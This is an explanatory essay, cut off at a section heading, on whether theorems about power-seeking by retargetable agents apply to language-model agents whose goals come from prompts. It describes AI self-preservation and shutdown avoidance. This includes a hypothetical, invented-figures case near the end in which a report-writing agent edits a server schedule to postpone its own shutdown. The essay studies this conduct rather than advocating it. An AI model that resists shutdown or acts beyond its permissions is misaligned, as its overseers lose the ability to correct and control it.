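# Do power-seeking theorems for retargetable agents apply to goals set by human prompts?

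## Power-seeking, goals and prompts

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means help with a wide range of final goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. The usual candidates for such means are staying active, keeping options open and gaining resources, which researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety often group together as "power-seeking". They care about the idea because it would predict trouble even from a system that nobody meant to be hostile. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares the danger with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable agent with a bad objective would work against the people trying to stop it.

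The case for instrumental convergence was informal for a long time, until Alexander Turner and his colleagues turned part of it into theorems about most possible goals. AI agents built on language models get their goals from instructions that people type. Whether the theorems apply to those goals depends a good deal on what "most" means.

### A claim about many goals at once

The standard wording of the thesis comes from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that these things are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Self-preservation is the simplest case. When an agent's goal extends some way into the future, the agent can usually help achieve it if it is still around. An agent can therefore pursue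 self-preservation without fearing death, as long as it has such a goal and some skill at working out how to achieve it.

Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a very intelligent machine would do. If its designers can reliably give it a chosen goal, anyone who knows the goal can predict that the machine will pursue it. If it is a copy of a human mind, it may inherit human motives. An observer who knows almost nothing about the goal can safely predict only what the machine would do under nearly any goal it might have. The instrumental convergence thesis covers a range of goals for this reason, and it is most useful when the goal is unknown. Someone who knows that an agent's task is to sort a spreadsheet can reason directly from that task.

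That does not make modest goals an exception. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check that there really are 32, and it would keep checking as long as doing so had no downside and no other action would serve its goal better. The first condition matters, though, and Bostrom grants that agents without easy ways of getting resources may often find the effort not worthwhile.

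The step from the first half of the thesis to the second is also open to doubt, because an agent can decline to take a means that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two halves and points out that money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but this doesn't imply that Thorstad would rob a bank, because other things Thorstad cares about weigh against it.

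### A small world with an off switch

A proof about "most goals" needs a precise model of goals and of the world in which an agent pursues them. Turner's group used the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards). A *state* is a complete situation at one moment. An *action* takes the agent from one state to the next, sometimes partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. A *reward function* represents a goal formally by giving each state a number for how good it is. The *discount rate*, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count: a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to distant rewards. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns a larger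 discounted total.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate their theory with a world of eight states. (The paper reached its published form in 2021, and the results described here are the ones in that version.) From the start the agent has three actions:

- It can shut down, and then it stays shut down for ever.
- It can go left, through a doorway, into a room with two further states. It can rest in one of them, but from the other it must step straight back.
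- It can go right, through a doorway, into a room with two further states, and it can rest in either.

There is no way back from either room to the start.

Thorstad works through some rewards for this world. Suppose shutdown is worth 3, each inner state on the left 2, each inner state on the right 1, and everything else 0. Counting from the first step after the start, an agent that shuts down receives 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, or 3/(1−γ). An agent that goes left receives nothing in the doorway and 2 at every step after that, for a total of 2γ/(1−γ). Going right gives half as much, γ/(1−γ), because each inner state there is worth 1 instead of 2, so shutting down is best however patient the agent is.

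Now exchange two of the numbers, so that one inner state on the right is worth 3 and shutdown is worth 1. With γ at 0.9 the totals become 27 for going right, 18 for going left and 10 for shutdown. The same collection of numbers, attached to different states, has produced an agent that avoids the off switch. (A very impatient agent, with γ below one third, would still shut down, because the doorway costs it a step without reward.)

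The 2021 result generalises this kind of exchange. Everything the agent can do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room, which also offers an extra place to rest. In the paper's terms, the right side "contains a copy" of the left. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, swapping the rewards of each left-hand state and its counterpart makes right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right. Therefore, at every discount rate, at least half of the rearranged versions of any reward function make going right at least as good as going left.

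The proof for shutdown is narrower. It covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. Such an agent's average reward depends only on where it ends up, and shutdown is one end state, while the rooms contain three others. Thorstad's restatement extends the shutdown comparison to every discount rate, which the original proof does not establish. The doorways are an obstacle to this extension because they delay rewards from the rooms, while rewards from shutdown start at once.

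One of the paper's larger examples is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. The example keeps the rules of movement but replaces the score with other reward functions. Under most of them, the optimal player avoids dying straight away, because a living player can still reach thousands of final situations. Yet, as the paper notes, most of those reward functions do not resemble the score the game's designers chose.

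### Permutations, orbits and two meanings of "most"

A *permutation* is a relabelling of outcomes that changes which outcome gets which reward. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all variants that permutations can produce from it. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) simplify Pac-Man to three outcomes to show a whole orbit. The player dies to a nearby ghost, survives and eats a cherry, or survives and eats an apple. Each outcome gets a different one of the rewards 10, 5 and 0.

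| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six variants favour survival because two of the three outcomes require it. If some values are equal, the orbit is smaller. For example, a reward of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others has only three variants, two of which favour survival.

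This is easily read as a statement about goals drawn at random from a uniform distribution. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, survival is best with probability two thirds, because each outcome has the same chance of getting the highest reward. The two readings agree in this case, which is probably why people conflate them.

The theorem's claim still differs from a claim about a uniform distribution over reward functions. A uniform distribution fixes how likely every region of the space is, while the theorem assigns no such probabilities. It treats each orbit separately and counts every member of the orbit equally. In every orbit, at least as many members favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one, so the result doesn't depend on whether the orbit of (10, 5, 0) is likelier than the orbit of (1, 0, 0).

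The vote can be read as a probability only if the members of each orbit are equally likely. A uniform distribution meets that condition, and so do many others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this point explicitly in a related model. Tarsney's "randomly generated" goals must be as likely as their permutations, but they need not come from a uniform distribution, and the values of different outcomes need not be independent. Tarsney wants to capture an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals.

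Once the observer knows something about which goals are likely, the count and the probability can point to different outcomes. Suppose a designer picks the first row of the table 80 per cent of the time and each of the other five rows 4 per cent of the time. Death is then the best outcome in 84 per cent of cases, although the count is still four to two in favour of survival and the theorem is still true. Turner and colleagues have a version of the theorem for uneven distributions like this one, in which at least half of all possible relabellings of the distribution make survival at least as likely to be best as death. But the designer's actual distribution can be in the other half. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that counting every member of an orbit equally is a convention (the counting measure), and that some members may be likelier than others in practice.

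*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper critical of research on AI "scheming", gives a third reading. It explains instrumental convergence as the claim that power maximises the return averaged over all theoretically possible reward functions. Unlike a vote, an average depends on how much each goal gains, not only on which side it is on. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the two measures give different results. With rewards drawn uniformly, one action leads to a state with the higher average value but is optimal only a third of the time.

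### How a language model gets its goal

In the eight-state world, the goal is given as a complete table of numbers. With a language model agent, according to Tarsney, a person usually states the goal in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and surrounding software carries it out and feeds back the results so that the model can revise the plan. Developers train the model once, and the same trained model may then repair a program for one person and plan a holiday for another. Only the text it is given differs at the outset. Nothing in this arrangement requires a goal to persist from one task to the next.

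A prompt also leaves a lot out. Someone who asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon has not specified how good every possible state of the world would be, so the model has to fill the gaps from what it learned in training. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. A reply in a conversation doesn't guarantee how the model would act, but this one does show that the goal a model works with can differ from the words of its prompt.

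A reward function in training is also not quite the same thing as a goal. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that presented the early version of the theory. He wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and objected that it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

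Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It requires only that the agent be *retargetable*, meaning, roughly, that permuting whatever input sets its aim can switch it from one set of outcomes to another. Turner and Tadepalli call this input a parameter, θ. It can be a reward function or something else, and a prompt looks like a natural candidate. One could write all six rows of the Pac-Man table as instructions ("get the cherry, or failing that the apple, and avoid the ghost at all costs"), and a capable model could presumably follow any of them.

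However, people would not send those six instructions equally often. Players who want to do well would send the two that put death last, and both of those favour survival, so in this example human habits strengthen the conclusion. Elsewhere they could weaken it. For example, an instruction to finish a job and then switch off is only one variant among many in the count, but a person may give it every day. Turner and colleagues noted a form of this problem in 2021. They wrote that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking in the situations their theorems cover, but that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which may still be hard to do. With prompts, everyone who uses the system sets goals, not just a few designers, and their requests follow patterns. It is therefore unclear whether a result about most possible goals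 tells us anything about the goals that people set.

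## What the retargetability theorem proves

In their NeurIPS 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli replaced the rough idea of retargetability with exact conditions and showed how lopsided the count within each orbit must be when those conditions hold.

### The definitions

We call the two sets of outcomes A and B. In the simplified Pac-Man game, A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. f(A | θ) is the probability that the agent ends up with an outcome in A when its parameter is θ, and f(B | θ) is the same probability for B. A parameter "favours" A if f(A | θ) is greater than f(B | θ). An agent that chooses partly at random may still end up with an outcome in B when its parameter favours A.

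Definition 3.1 extends the *orbit* to any kind of parameter. The orbit of θ is the set of all variants φ·θ, where φ is a permutation of the d outcomes, so it has at most d! members. If a modeller allows only parameters in a set Θ, the orbit contains only the variants that belong to Θ.

Definition 3.2 gives "most" an exact meaning, with a factor n of at least 1. B beats A "for most parameters with factor n" if the following holds in every orbit:

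(number of members that favour B) ≥ n × (number of members that favour A)

Ties count for neither side. With n = 1, this is the 2021 definition, which is weaker than the word "most" suggests because an even split satisfies it.

A decision rule is *simply retargetable* from A to B (definition 3.3) if there is a single permutation φ such that, whenever the rule favours A under θ, it favours B under φ·θ. Take a Pac-Man player who always goes for the outcome with the highest utility. If death is best, swapping the values of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, so this player is simply retargetable from death to survival. The player is not simply retargetable from survival to death, because some parameters make the cherry best and others the apple, and no single permutation can move both of those values onto death.

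A rule is *multiply retargetable* (definition 3.5) if, for each orbit, there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every orbit member favouring A:

1. Each of the n permutations turns it into a parameter that favours B.
2. Each of the resulting parameters is in Θ.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different members that favour A.

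Theorem 3.6 then shows that a rule with n such permutations favours B over A for most parameters, with factor n. Simple retargetability gives the same conclusion with n = 1 (proposition 3.4). *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, a 2023 paper, restates the theorem for an agent choosing between two sets of actions in a particular state.

### The counting argument

If *m* members of an orbit favour A, applying φ₁ to each of them gives *m* members that favour B. These are all different, because a permutation never turns two different parameters into the same one. Applying φ₂ gives another *m* members that favour B, and by condition 3 none of them is in the first batch. After all n permutations, at least n × *m* distinct members of the orbit favour B. The proof does not involve reward, optimality or power.

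The utilities for Pac-Man are listed here in the order death, cherry, apple. A maximiser chooses death under (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Swapping death's value with the cherry's gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), and swapping it with the apple's gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). These four are all different and favour survival, so n is 2.

Without condition 3, the factor can be wrong. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial rule for the same three outcomes under which three variants favour death and three favour survival. Each of the two swaps turns every variant that favours death into one that favours survival, which would give a factor of 2 if the resulting variants were all different. But the swaps produce only three survival variants, each of them twice, so the true factor is 1.

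A factor of n also means that at least n/(n+1) of each orbit either favours B or is tied. If *m* members favour A, at least n × *m* favour B, so those favouring A make up at most 1/(n+1) of the orbit. The bound has to count ties for B, because a rule that was always indifferent between A and B would satisfy the theorem for every n even though no parameter would strictly favour B.

Turner and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that a larger advantage in options would produce a stronger tendency, and the factor n confirms this. Their eight-state world has three resting places besides shutdown, so avoiding shutdown must be optimal in the long run for at least three quarters of each orbit, up from half. For the full Pac-Man game, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

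Condition 2 can take account of which goals are plausible, because Θ can be limited to those goals. Suppose that Θ contains only (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0). Swapping death and the cherry gives a member of this set, but swapping death and the apple does not, so the factor falls to 1 and the split is even. If Θ contains only the two variants that put death first, the theorem doesn't apply. Whatever Θ contains, its members count equally within each orbit.

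The theorem therefore describes how choices are spread over an orbit and can't predict what an agent with one given parameter will do. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, also describes the result as a tendency across orbits of objectives rather than a fact about any fixed agent.

### Four ways of choosing, and one that fails

Turner and Tadepalli run the Pac-Man example with four kinds of agent. The maximiser takes the outcome with the highest utility, and the minimiser takes the one with the lowest. The Boltzmann chooser picks at random but favours better outcomes. Its probability of picking an outcome with utility u is proportional to e^(u/T), where T is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is (here T = 1). The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold, here 3. This table gives each agent's probability of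 surviving.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

The minimiser and the maximiser each favour survival in four variants, though not the same four. This is because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative, which has its own orbit. The Boltzmann chooser favours the same side as the maximiser in every row.

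Unlike the other agents, the satisficer strictly favours survival in only two of the six variants. Two outcomes always reach its threshold, the one worth 10 and the one worth 5. In the other four variants death is one of them, so the satisficer dies half the time and the result is a tie. Turner and Tadepalli write in a caption that two thirds of the variants strictly favour survival for all four agents, but their own figures for the satisficer give one third. The theorem still holds, because it requires at least twice as many variants to strictly favour survival as death, and here the counts are two and zero.

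Averaged over the six rows, each agent, including the satisficer, survives two thirds of the time. The agents' choices don't depend on the names of the outcomes, so across a whole orbit they choose each of the three outcomes equally often, and they survive in two of the three.

An agent that always chooses death isn't retargetable, because all six variants favour death and no permutation changes that. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it. An agent that ignores its utility function and picks one of the three outcomes at random does count as retargetable from death to survival. It survives two thirds of the time under every parameter, so there is no parameter favouring death for the conditions to test. An agent that always took the cherry would count for the same reason. Formally, retargetability requires only that any parameter favouring A can be permuted into one favouring B, so an agent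 can be retargetable without responding to its parameter, despite what the word suggests.

The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns death into survival, so n is 5.

### Rules that depend only on expected utility

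Theorem A.13 covers a large family of agents at once, which avoids checking the conditions separately for each agent. It also covers options with uncertain results. An *outcome lottery* gives a probability to each outcome, such as an even chance of the cherry or the apple. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A decision rule is *determined by expected utility* if it depends only on the expected utilities of the available options and the number of options.

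Let C be the set of all lotteries the agent can choose, with A and B as parts of it. The theorem has two conditions:

- B contains n copies of A. This means that there are n permutations, each of which only swaps outcomes in pairs, and each of which turns A into some part of B. Each permutation must also leave the copies made by the others as they are.
- Each of these permutations leaves C as a whole unchanged. It may shuffle the options, but it can't add or remove any.

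Every rule determined by expected utility then favours B over A for most utility functions with factor n.

To see why, suppose that A is likelier than B under a utility function u. Let φ be one of the permutations, and let B₁ be the copy of A that it produces. Relabelling the lotteries and the utilities together leaves every expected utility the same. So under the permuted utility function, the agent picks from B₁ exactly as often as it picked from A before, and from A exactly as often as it picked from B₁ before. Because B₁ is part of B, B is now at least as likely as A was, and A is now at most as likely as B was. Since A was likelier than B under u, B is now likelier than A.

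Besides the four agents in the table, the result covers an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them, one that aims for an expected utility as close as possible to 4, and any mixture of these rules. It also covers a *quantiliser*, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options and which AI safety researchers have proposed as a milder alternative to maximising. Weakening the agent's drive to maximise is therefore not enough to avoid the result. For quantilisers, though, the proof assumes that all options are equally likely before the agent looks at their utilities. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that it's enough for every option in B to start out at least as likely as every option in A. Some condition like this is necessary, because if the starting distribution puts 98 per cent on death and the "top fraction" is the whole distribution, the agent nearly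 always dies, whatever its utilities.

The condition about copies requires more than B having more outcomes. Suppose that Pac-Man can either die or take a gamble with equal chances of the cherry and the apple, but cannot choose which fruit he gets. Survival still leads to two outcomes and death to one. The gamble is worth 2.5 when death is worth 10, 5 when death is worth 5, and 7.5 when death is worth 0. A maximiser therefore chooses death in two variants, chooses survival in two, and is indifferent in two, so the earlier tendency towards survival came from being able to choose between the fruits.

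The condition that C stays the same is also necessary. Suppose that the options are death, the cherry, and a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of death and a 10 per cent chance of the apple. Across the orbit of (10, 5, 0), a maximiser chooses the cherry in three variants and death in only two, even though death and the cherry are copies of each other. The lottery is close to death in value, and in the remaining variant the maximiser chooses it where it would otherwise have chosen death.

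Tarsney also uses permuted copies to compare an agent's options when its goals are randomly generated. If one position gives access to a permuted copy of everything another offers, there is a weak tendency to prefer the first, meaning the agent is at least as likely to prefer it as the second. For a strict tendency, Tarsney requires the copy to lie entirely in the interior of the larger set.

The theorem counts only whole copies, which sometimes makes it weaker than it might be. If A has two outcomes and B has three, only one copy fits, so n is 1. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the factor should be 3/2 in such cases but do not prove it.

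### Retargeting actions and retargeting outcomes

The theorem doesn't specify what the members of A and B are, and the choice can reverse its prediction. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Let A be the action "down", which leads down a ladder, and let B be the other four actions.

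An agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward is retargetable from A to B with factor 4, because swapping the reward for "down" with that of any other action changes its choice. The same is true of a simple learner that tries the actions over 100 trials and then sticks with the one that seems best. Such agents avoid the ladder under most rewards.

Now suppose the player will die unless it takes the ladder. An agent that is retargetable over actions still tends to do something else, and dies. An agent that is retargetable over final outcomes tends to take the ladder, because a dead player can't reach most of those outcomes. The same mathematics therefore predicts survival or death depending on which choices the parameter redirects, and only retargeting over final outcomes gives the familiar argument for self-preservation. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference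 between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

They then ask whether an agent leaves the first room of the temple. If it can plan perfectly and its reward depends on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps, the factor is the number of possible screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. This number is very large because the rest of the temple allows far more combinations of rooms, points and items.

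But people rarely write a reward function that gives every screen its own arbitrary number. A more realistic one gives a value to each kind of item the player is carrying at the end: keys, swords, torches and amulets. Only the key is in the first room. If every kind of item has a positive value, the number of options that matter shrinks to four, and the factor drops to 3. The game and the agent's planning ability are the same as before, so the tendency is weaker only because of how the goal is expressed.

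### Why better learners are more retargetable

Real systems don't search through every possible game, so Turner and Tadepalli turn to agents that learn by reinforcement. Here θ is the reward function used in training, and the retargetable thing is the training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. Power-seeking is a property of the policy that comes out. (A prompt would be another kind of parameter, since it steers a model that has already been through training.)

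DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, fails the condition. In published experiments, the standard version scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so it never picked up the first key. If the only rewards are for carrying items, DQN gets zero reward throughout training, whatever values the designer assigns to the sword or the amulet. Changing those values therefore can't change what it learns, and it stays in the first room under all of them, like the Pac-Man agent that always chooses death.

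A better explorer, such as an algorithm that can find its way through the next three rooms to a sword, meets the condition. If training produces a policy that stays behind with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, so training with the two values swapped produces a policy that gets the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that solved the game, to be even more retargetable because it can discover and return to more of the temple, but they argue this informally and do not prove it.

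They also speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them toward many different outcomes. An algorithm that could only train a robot to clean one room would be much less useful than one that could train it for whatever task its owner had in mind. If this is right, retargetability will tend to grow with capability. In their view, the agents of 2022 did not resist shutdown because they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour, whatever the reward.

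This argument has a gap, because greater skill doesn't necessarily make an agent retargetable. DQN was unretargetable in the game because it was incompetent, but an agent can also be unretargetable because it is biased towards certain outcomes, like the agent that always picks death. Becoming more skilled removes the incompetence but may not remove such a bias. A capable system that stayed in the room whatever the reward would still fall outside the theorem.

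### "Most" can run in a circle

B can beat A for most parameters, and A can beat a third set for most parameters, without B beating the third set for most parameters. In the comments on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment researchers, a user called paulom gave an example with three options and three parameters, all in one orbit. The numbers are the values of f.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
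|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Option Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Option Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

X beats Y under parameters 2 and 3, Y beats Z under 1 and 3, and Z beats X under 1 and 2. So each option beats the next with factor 2, and the ranking forms a cycle. Dividing every number by 6 turns the columns into proper probabilities and preserves the cycle. This pattern is called Condorcet's paradox in voting theory. It arises because the definition depends only on how many parameters favor each option, not on how strongly they favor it.

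Turner and Tadepalli proved only a limited form of transitivity, in which one comparison in the chain holds for "most" parameters and every other comparison holds for all of them. This is enough for their own proofs, but nobody can safely chain together several claims about what most goals favour. Suppose that most variants favour gaining resources over doing nothing, and that most favour doing nothing over shutting down. For an agent that chooses probabilistically, it doesn't follow that most favour gaining resources over shutting down.

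The proposed repair adds up the values of f over each orbit instead of counting wins. B then beats A with factor n if, leaving out ties, B's total is at least n times A's in every orbit. In the table, all three options have a total of 6, so they tie and the cycle disappears. With n = 1, the new relation is fully transitive. The repair requires a stronger form of retargetability, in which the permuted parameter must favour B by at least as much as the original parameter favoured A.

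The same writer's *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a post on which information different agents would find useful, shows that the original relation is transitive when f can only be 0 or 1. This is the case when f records whether an option is optimal, so the results about optimal agents still hold. The post also notes that, under any distribution that treats permuted goals alike, n copies make it at least n times as likely that B is optimal and A isn't as that A is optimal and B isn't. This doesn't mean that B is n times as likely to be optimal overall, because A and B may often be optimal together.

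Tarsney finds that a ranking of options by power can't be extended indefinitely. Beyond a certain point, having more power no longer guarantees that an option is at least as likely to be preferred under a randomly generated goal.

### The limits its authors state

Turner and Tadepalli say explicitly that they haven't proved that anyone will build AI agents that seek power over the world. They list three situations in which their results would not apply or would not be worrying. The agent might share human interests, in which case some self-preservation is welcome. For example, a robot that makes maps should keep itself from being switched off by accident. The agent's decisions might not be retargetable. Or they might be retargetable only over actions, which seems less dangerous but also less useful.

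Some of the limits are mathematical. Turner and Tadepalli analysed planning and reinforcement learning, and they say only that the theorem "might in some way apply" to the training of other kinds of network. They did not see how to apply it to worlds with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe, a description that reasonably fits the real world. The proofs behind their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge* take several pages even though the analysis is partly informal, so checking the conditions for a realistic system would be hard. They also expect, but do not prove, that a procedure which approaches a retargetable rule over time will show the same tendencies after a finite number of steps.

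A single parameter can also make the theorem fail. The all-zero reward function is unchanged by every permutation, so it is the only member of its orbit. If training with no reward leaves the agent in the first room, as it probably would, then that orbit has one member favouring "stay" and none favouring "leave", and the theorem fails for any Θ that includes the all-zero function. Turner and Tadepalli therefore exclude this function from their analysis of learning agents.

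The step from reward functions to the agent's own goals is the least certain. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that training on a reward doesn't ensure that the agent will pursue that reward in new situations. The paper suggests that a very capable agent may come to represent goals internally, and that different rewards would instil different goals, roughly as rewiring a person's sense of pleasure would change their priorities. Its prediction that advanced training will produce power-seeking agents under most reward functions depends on this, and the paper calls it speculation.

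## The case for applying the theorem to goals given in prompts

Turner and Tadepalli had to speculate that different training rewards would give an agent different goals. Applying the theorem to goals given in prompts requires less speculation, because a person writes the goal down and gives it to the model, and anyone can change the text and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### What the theorem needs from a prompt

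Theorem 3.6 doesn't require a utility function or a competent agent. Its parameter can be a whole number from 1 to 6, so it can also be a paragraph of English, as long as someone can define what it means to permute the paragraph. The theorem can also apply to an erratic model, because it depends only on which of A and B is more likely under each prompt.

An informal version of this idea already appears in the comments on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a LessWrong post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team about why models sometimes resist shutdown. One commenter imagines a model that starts each session with a different utility function. The commenter argues that the same instrumental goals would still serve almost all of those functions best, so the model would show similar power-seeking in every session even though its final goal changed. The exceptions would be goals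 that conflict very directly with such behaviour.

A contributor to *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, another LessWrong discussion, argues that prompting or fine-tuning can produce instrumental behaviour in a text predictor by narrowing its predictions to ones that correspond to longer-term goals. Some people doubt that a text predictor has goals at all, and the contributor accepts that a model without such steering may show no instrumental behaviour. The contributor expects steering to produce more of this behaviour as models improve, because planning far ahead takes skill.

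Neither comment is a proof. The first commenter makes a claim about "almost all" utility functions but doesn't say how to count them.

### Usefulness as evidence of retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli link usefulness to retargetability, and the link looks even stronger for a general assistant. People pay for an assistant because one model will do many different jobs on request, which it couldn't do if its behaviour didn't depend on the prompt.

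Whether the theorem applies also depends on the assistant's competence. An assistant that can obey "wait here" but not "finish the project" is limited in the same way as DQN, which fails to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Better assistants don't have this limitation.

Turner once suggested imitation learning as a way to avoid the theorems, because a utility function can't retarget a system that only copies its training examples. Language models start out by imitating human text, but a prompt provides the adjustable input that plain imitation lacks, and developers put a lot of work into making models respond to it. The model may still keep a bias towards ordinary human behaviour.

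However, usefulness, like skill, doesn't guarantee that changing an agent's goal can move it from a particular A to a particular B. An assistant could write in forty languages and still stop the moment anyone switched it off. It would be retargetable across languages, but no change of task would make it carry on instead of stopping. The argument is strong only where people want things that the assistant can't deliver without reaching B.

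### Four reports and a shutdown

No published work seems to express the informal argument in the theorem's terms, so the construction below is a new illustration.

A company uses a language model agent to write reports on its north, south, east and west offices. The server will shut the agent down at six this evening. The north office has already sent its figures, and the other three will send theirs overnight. The agent can edit the server's schedule, so it could postpone its shutdown until the morning.

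- A is every course of events in which the agent lets the shutdown happen at six.
- B is every course of events in which it postpones the shutdown.
- The parameter is the prompt: "Get me the report on the north office", or the same sentence with another office. Θ contains these four prompts.
- f(B | prompt) is the share of runs in which the agent postpones, if someone runs it many times with that prompt.
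- A permutation swaps office names in the prompt.

Suppose the agent behaves like this (the figures are invented):

| Office in the prompt | Lets the shutdown happen (A) | Postpones it (B) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| South | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| East | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| West | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Only the north prompt favours A. Swapping "north" with "south", "east" or "west" turns it into a prompt that favours B, which meets condition 1. All three new prompts are in Θ, which meets condition 2, and they are all different, which meets condition 3. The agent is therefore retargetable from A to B with n = 3, and at least three times as many prompts favour postponing as favour shutting down on time.

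The theorem becomes useful when there are too many prompts to try. It adds nothing in a case this small, because anyone can count the rows. Suppose each prompt asks for one report and ranks the four offices by preference. Six of the 24 possible prompts put north first. If the agent goes after the first choice, the three swaps turn those six prompts into eighteen different ones that favour postponing. This is clear without running all 24. Turner and Tadepalli present this as a main advantage of their results, which describe most parameters even when it is impractical to work out the agent's decision for any one of them.

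If three offices in the example had sent their figures before six and one had not, the same reasoning would show that most prompts favour shutting down on time. So the theorem shows that prompted agents resist shutdown only if most of what someone could ask for in a prompt can't be achieved once the agent is off.

### Swapping features instead of world states

The 2021 theorems rely on swapping the rewards of complete states, which would make little sense for prompts. A complete state of the company's server includes every file and every setting. Swapping the values of two such states would produce an instruction of a kind nobody writes, such as "get me the north report unless the log file is exactly 4,016 lines long".

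Turner recognised the same problem with reward functions, where most permutations of a realistic reward are implausible because no simple rule would generate them. The remedy is to give each observable feature a weight and permute the weights, as with the keys and swords in *Montezuma's Revenge*. This method suits prompts well, because a prompt specifies a few features of the result and leaves out the rest. In the office example, the prompt gives one report a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, so swapping two names exchanges the corresponding weights.

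The choice of features can strengthen or weaken the tendency. In one of Turner's small worlds, an agent that goes left can end up in either of two states, and an agent that goes right can end up in any of three. The theorem for raw states guarantees only that going right is at least as good for half of each orbit. If the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on, and the agent can reach a triangle by going left or a circle and a star by going right, the guarantee rises to two thirds. But if a goal can be stated only in terms of "alive" and "dead", the split is even, however many ways there are of being alive. For prompts, the features are whatever ordinary language can pick out, and there is no agreed list of those.

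Turner also gives a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. Swapping two states and then describing them must give the same result as describing them and then swapping the features. In the office example, two relevant outcomes are "north report delivered, agent off" and "south report delivered, agent on". The condition holds if the description records only which report arrived. It fails if the description also records whether the agent shut down on time, because swapping "north" and "south" in the first outcome's description gives "south report delivered, agent off", which the agent can't bring about.

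An agent may give some weight to shutting down on time. Suppose it values the requested report at 10 and shutting down on time at c > 0. Under the north prompt, shutting down on time is worth 10 + c and postponing is worth at most 10. Under the south prompt, shutting down on time is worth c and postponing is worth 10. When c is below 10, an agent that maximises total value still postpones under three of the four prompts, so n is still 3. When c is above 10, it shuts down on time under all four, and swapping names doesn't change its choice.

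The prompt doesn't have to mention c. Thorstad takes GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours as a sign that models with a good grasp of morality are less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. In the theorem's terms, training can give a model values that stay the same when the prompt changes. The model is retargetable only if, given those values, the prompt can still determine whether it chooses A or B.

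### Prompts that don't permute well

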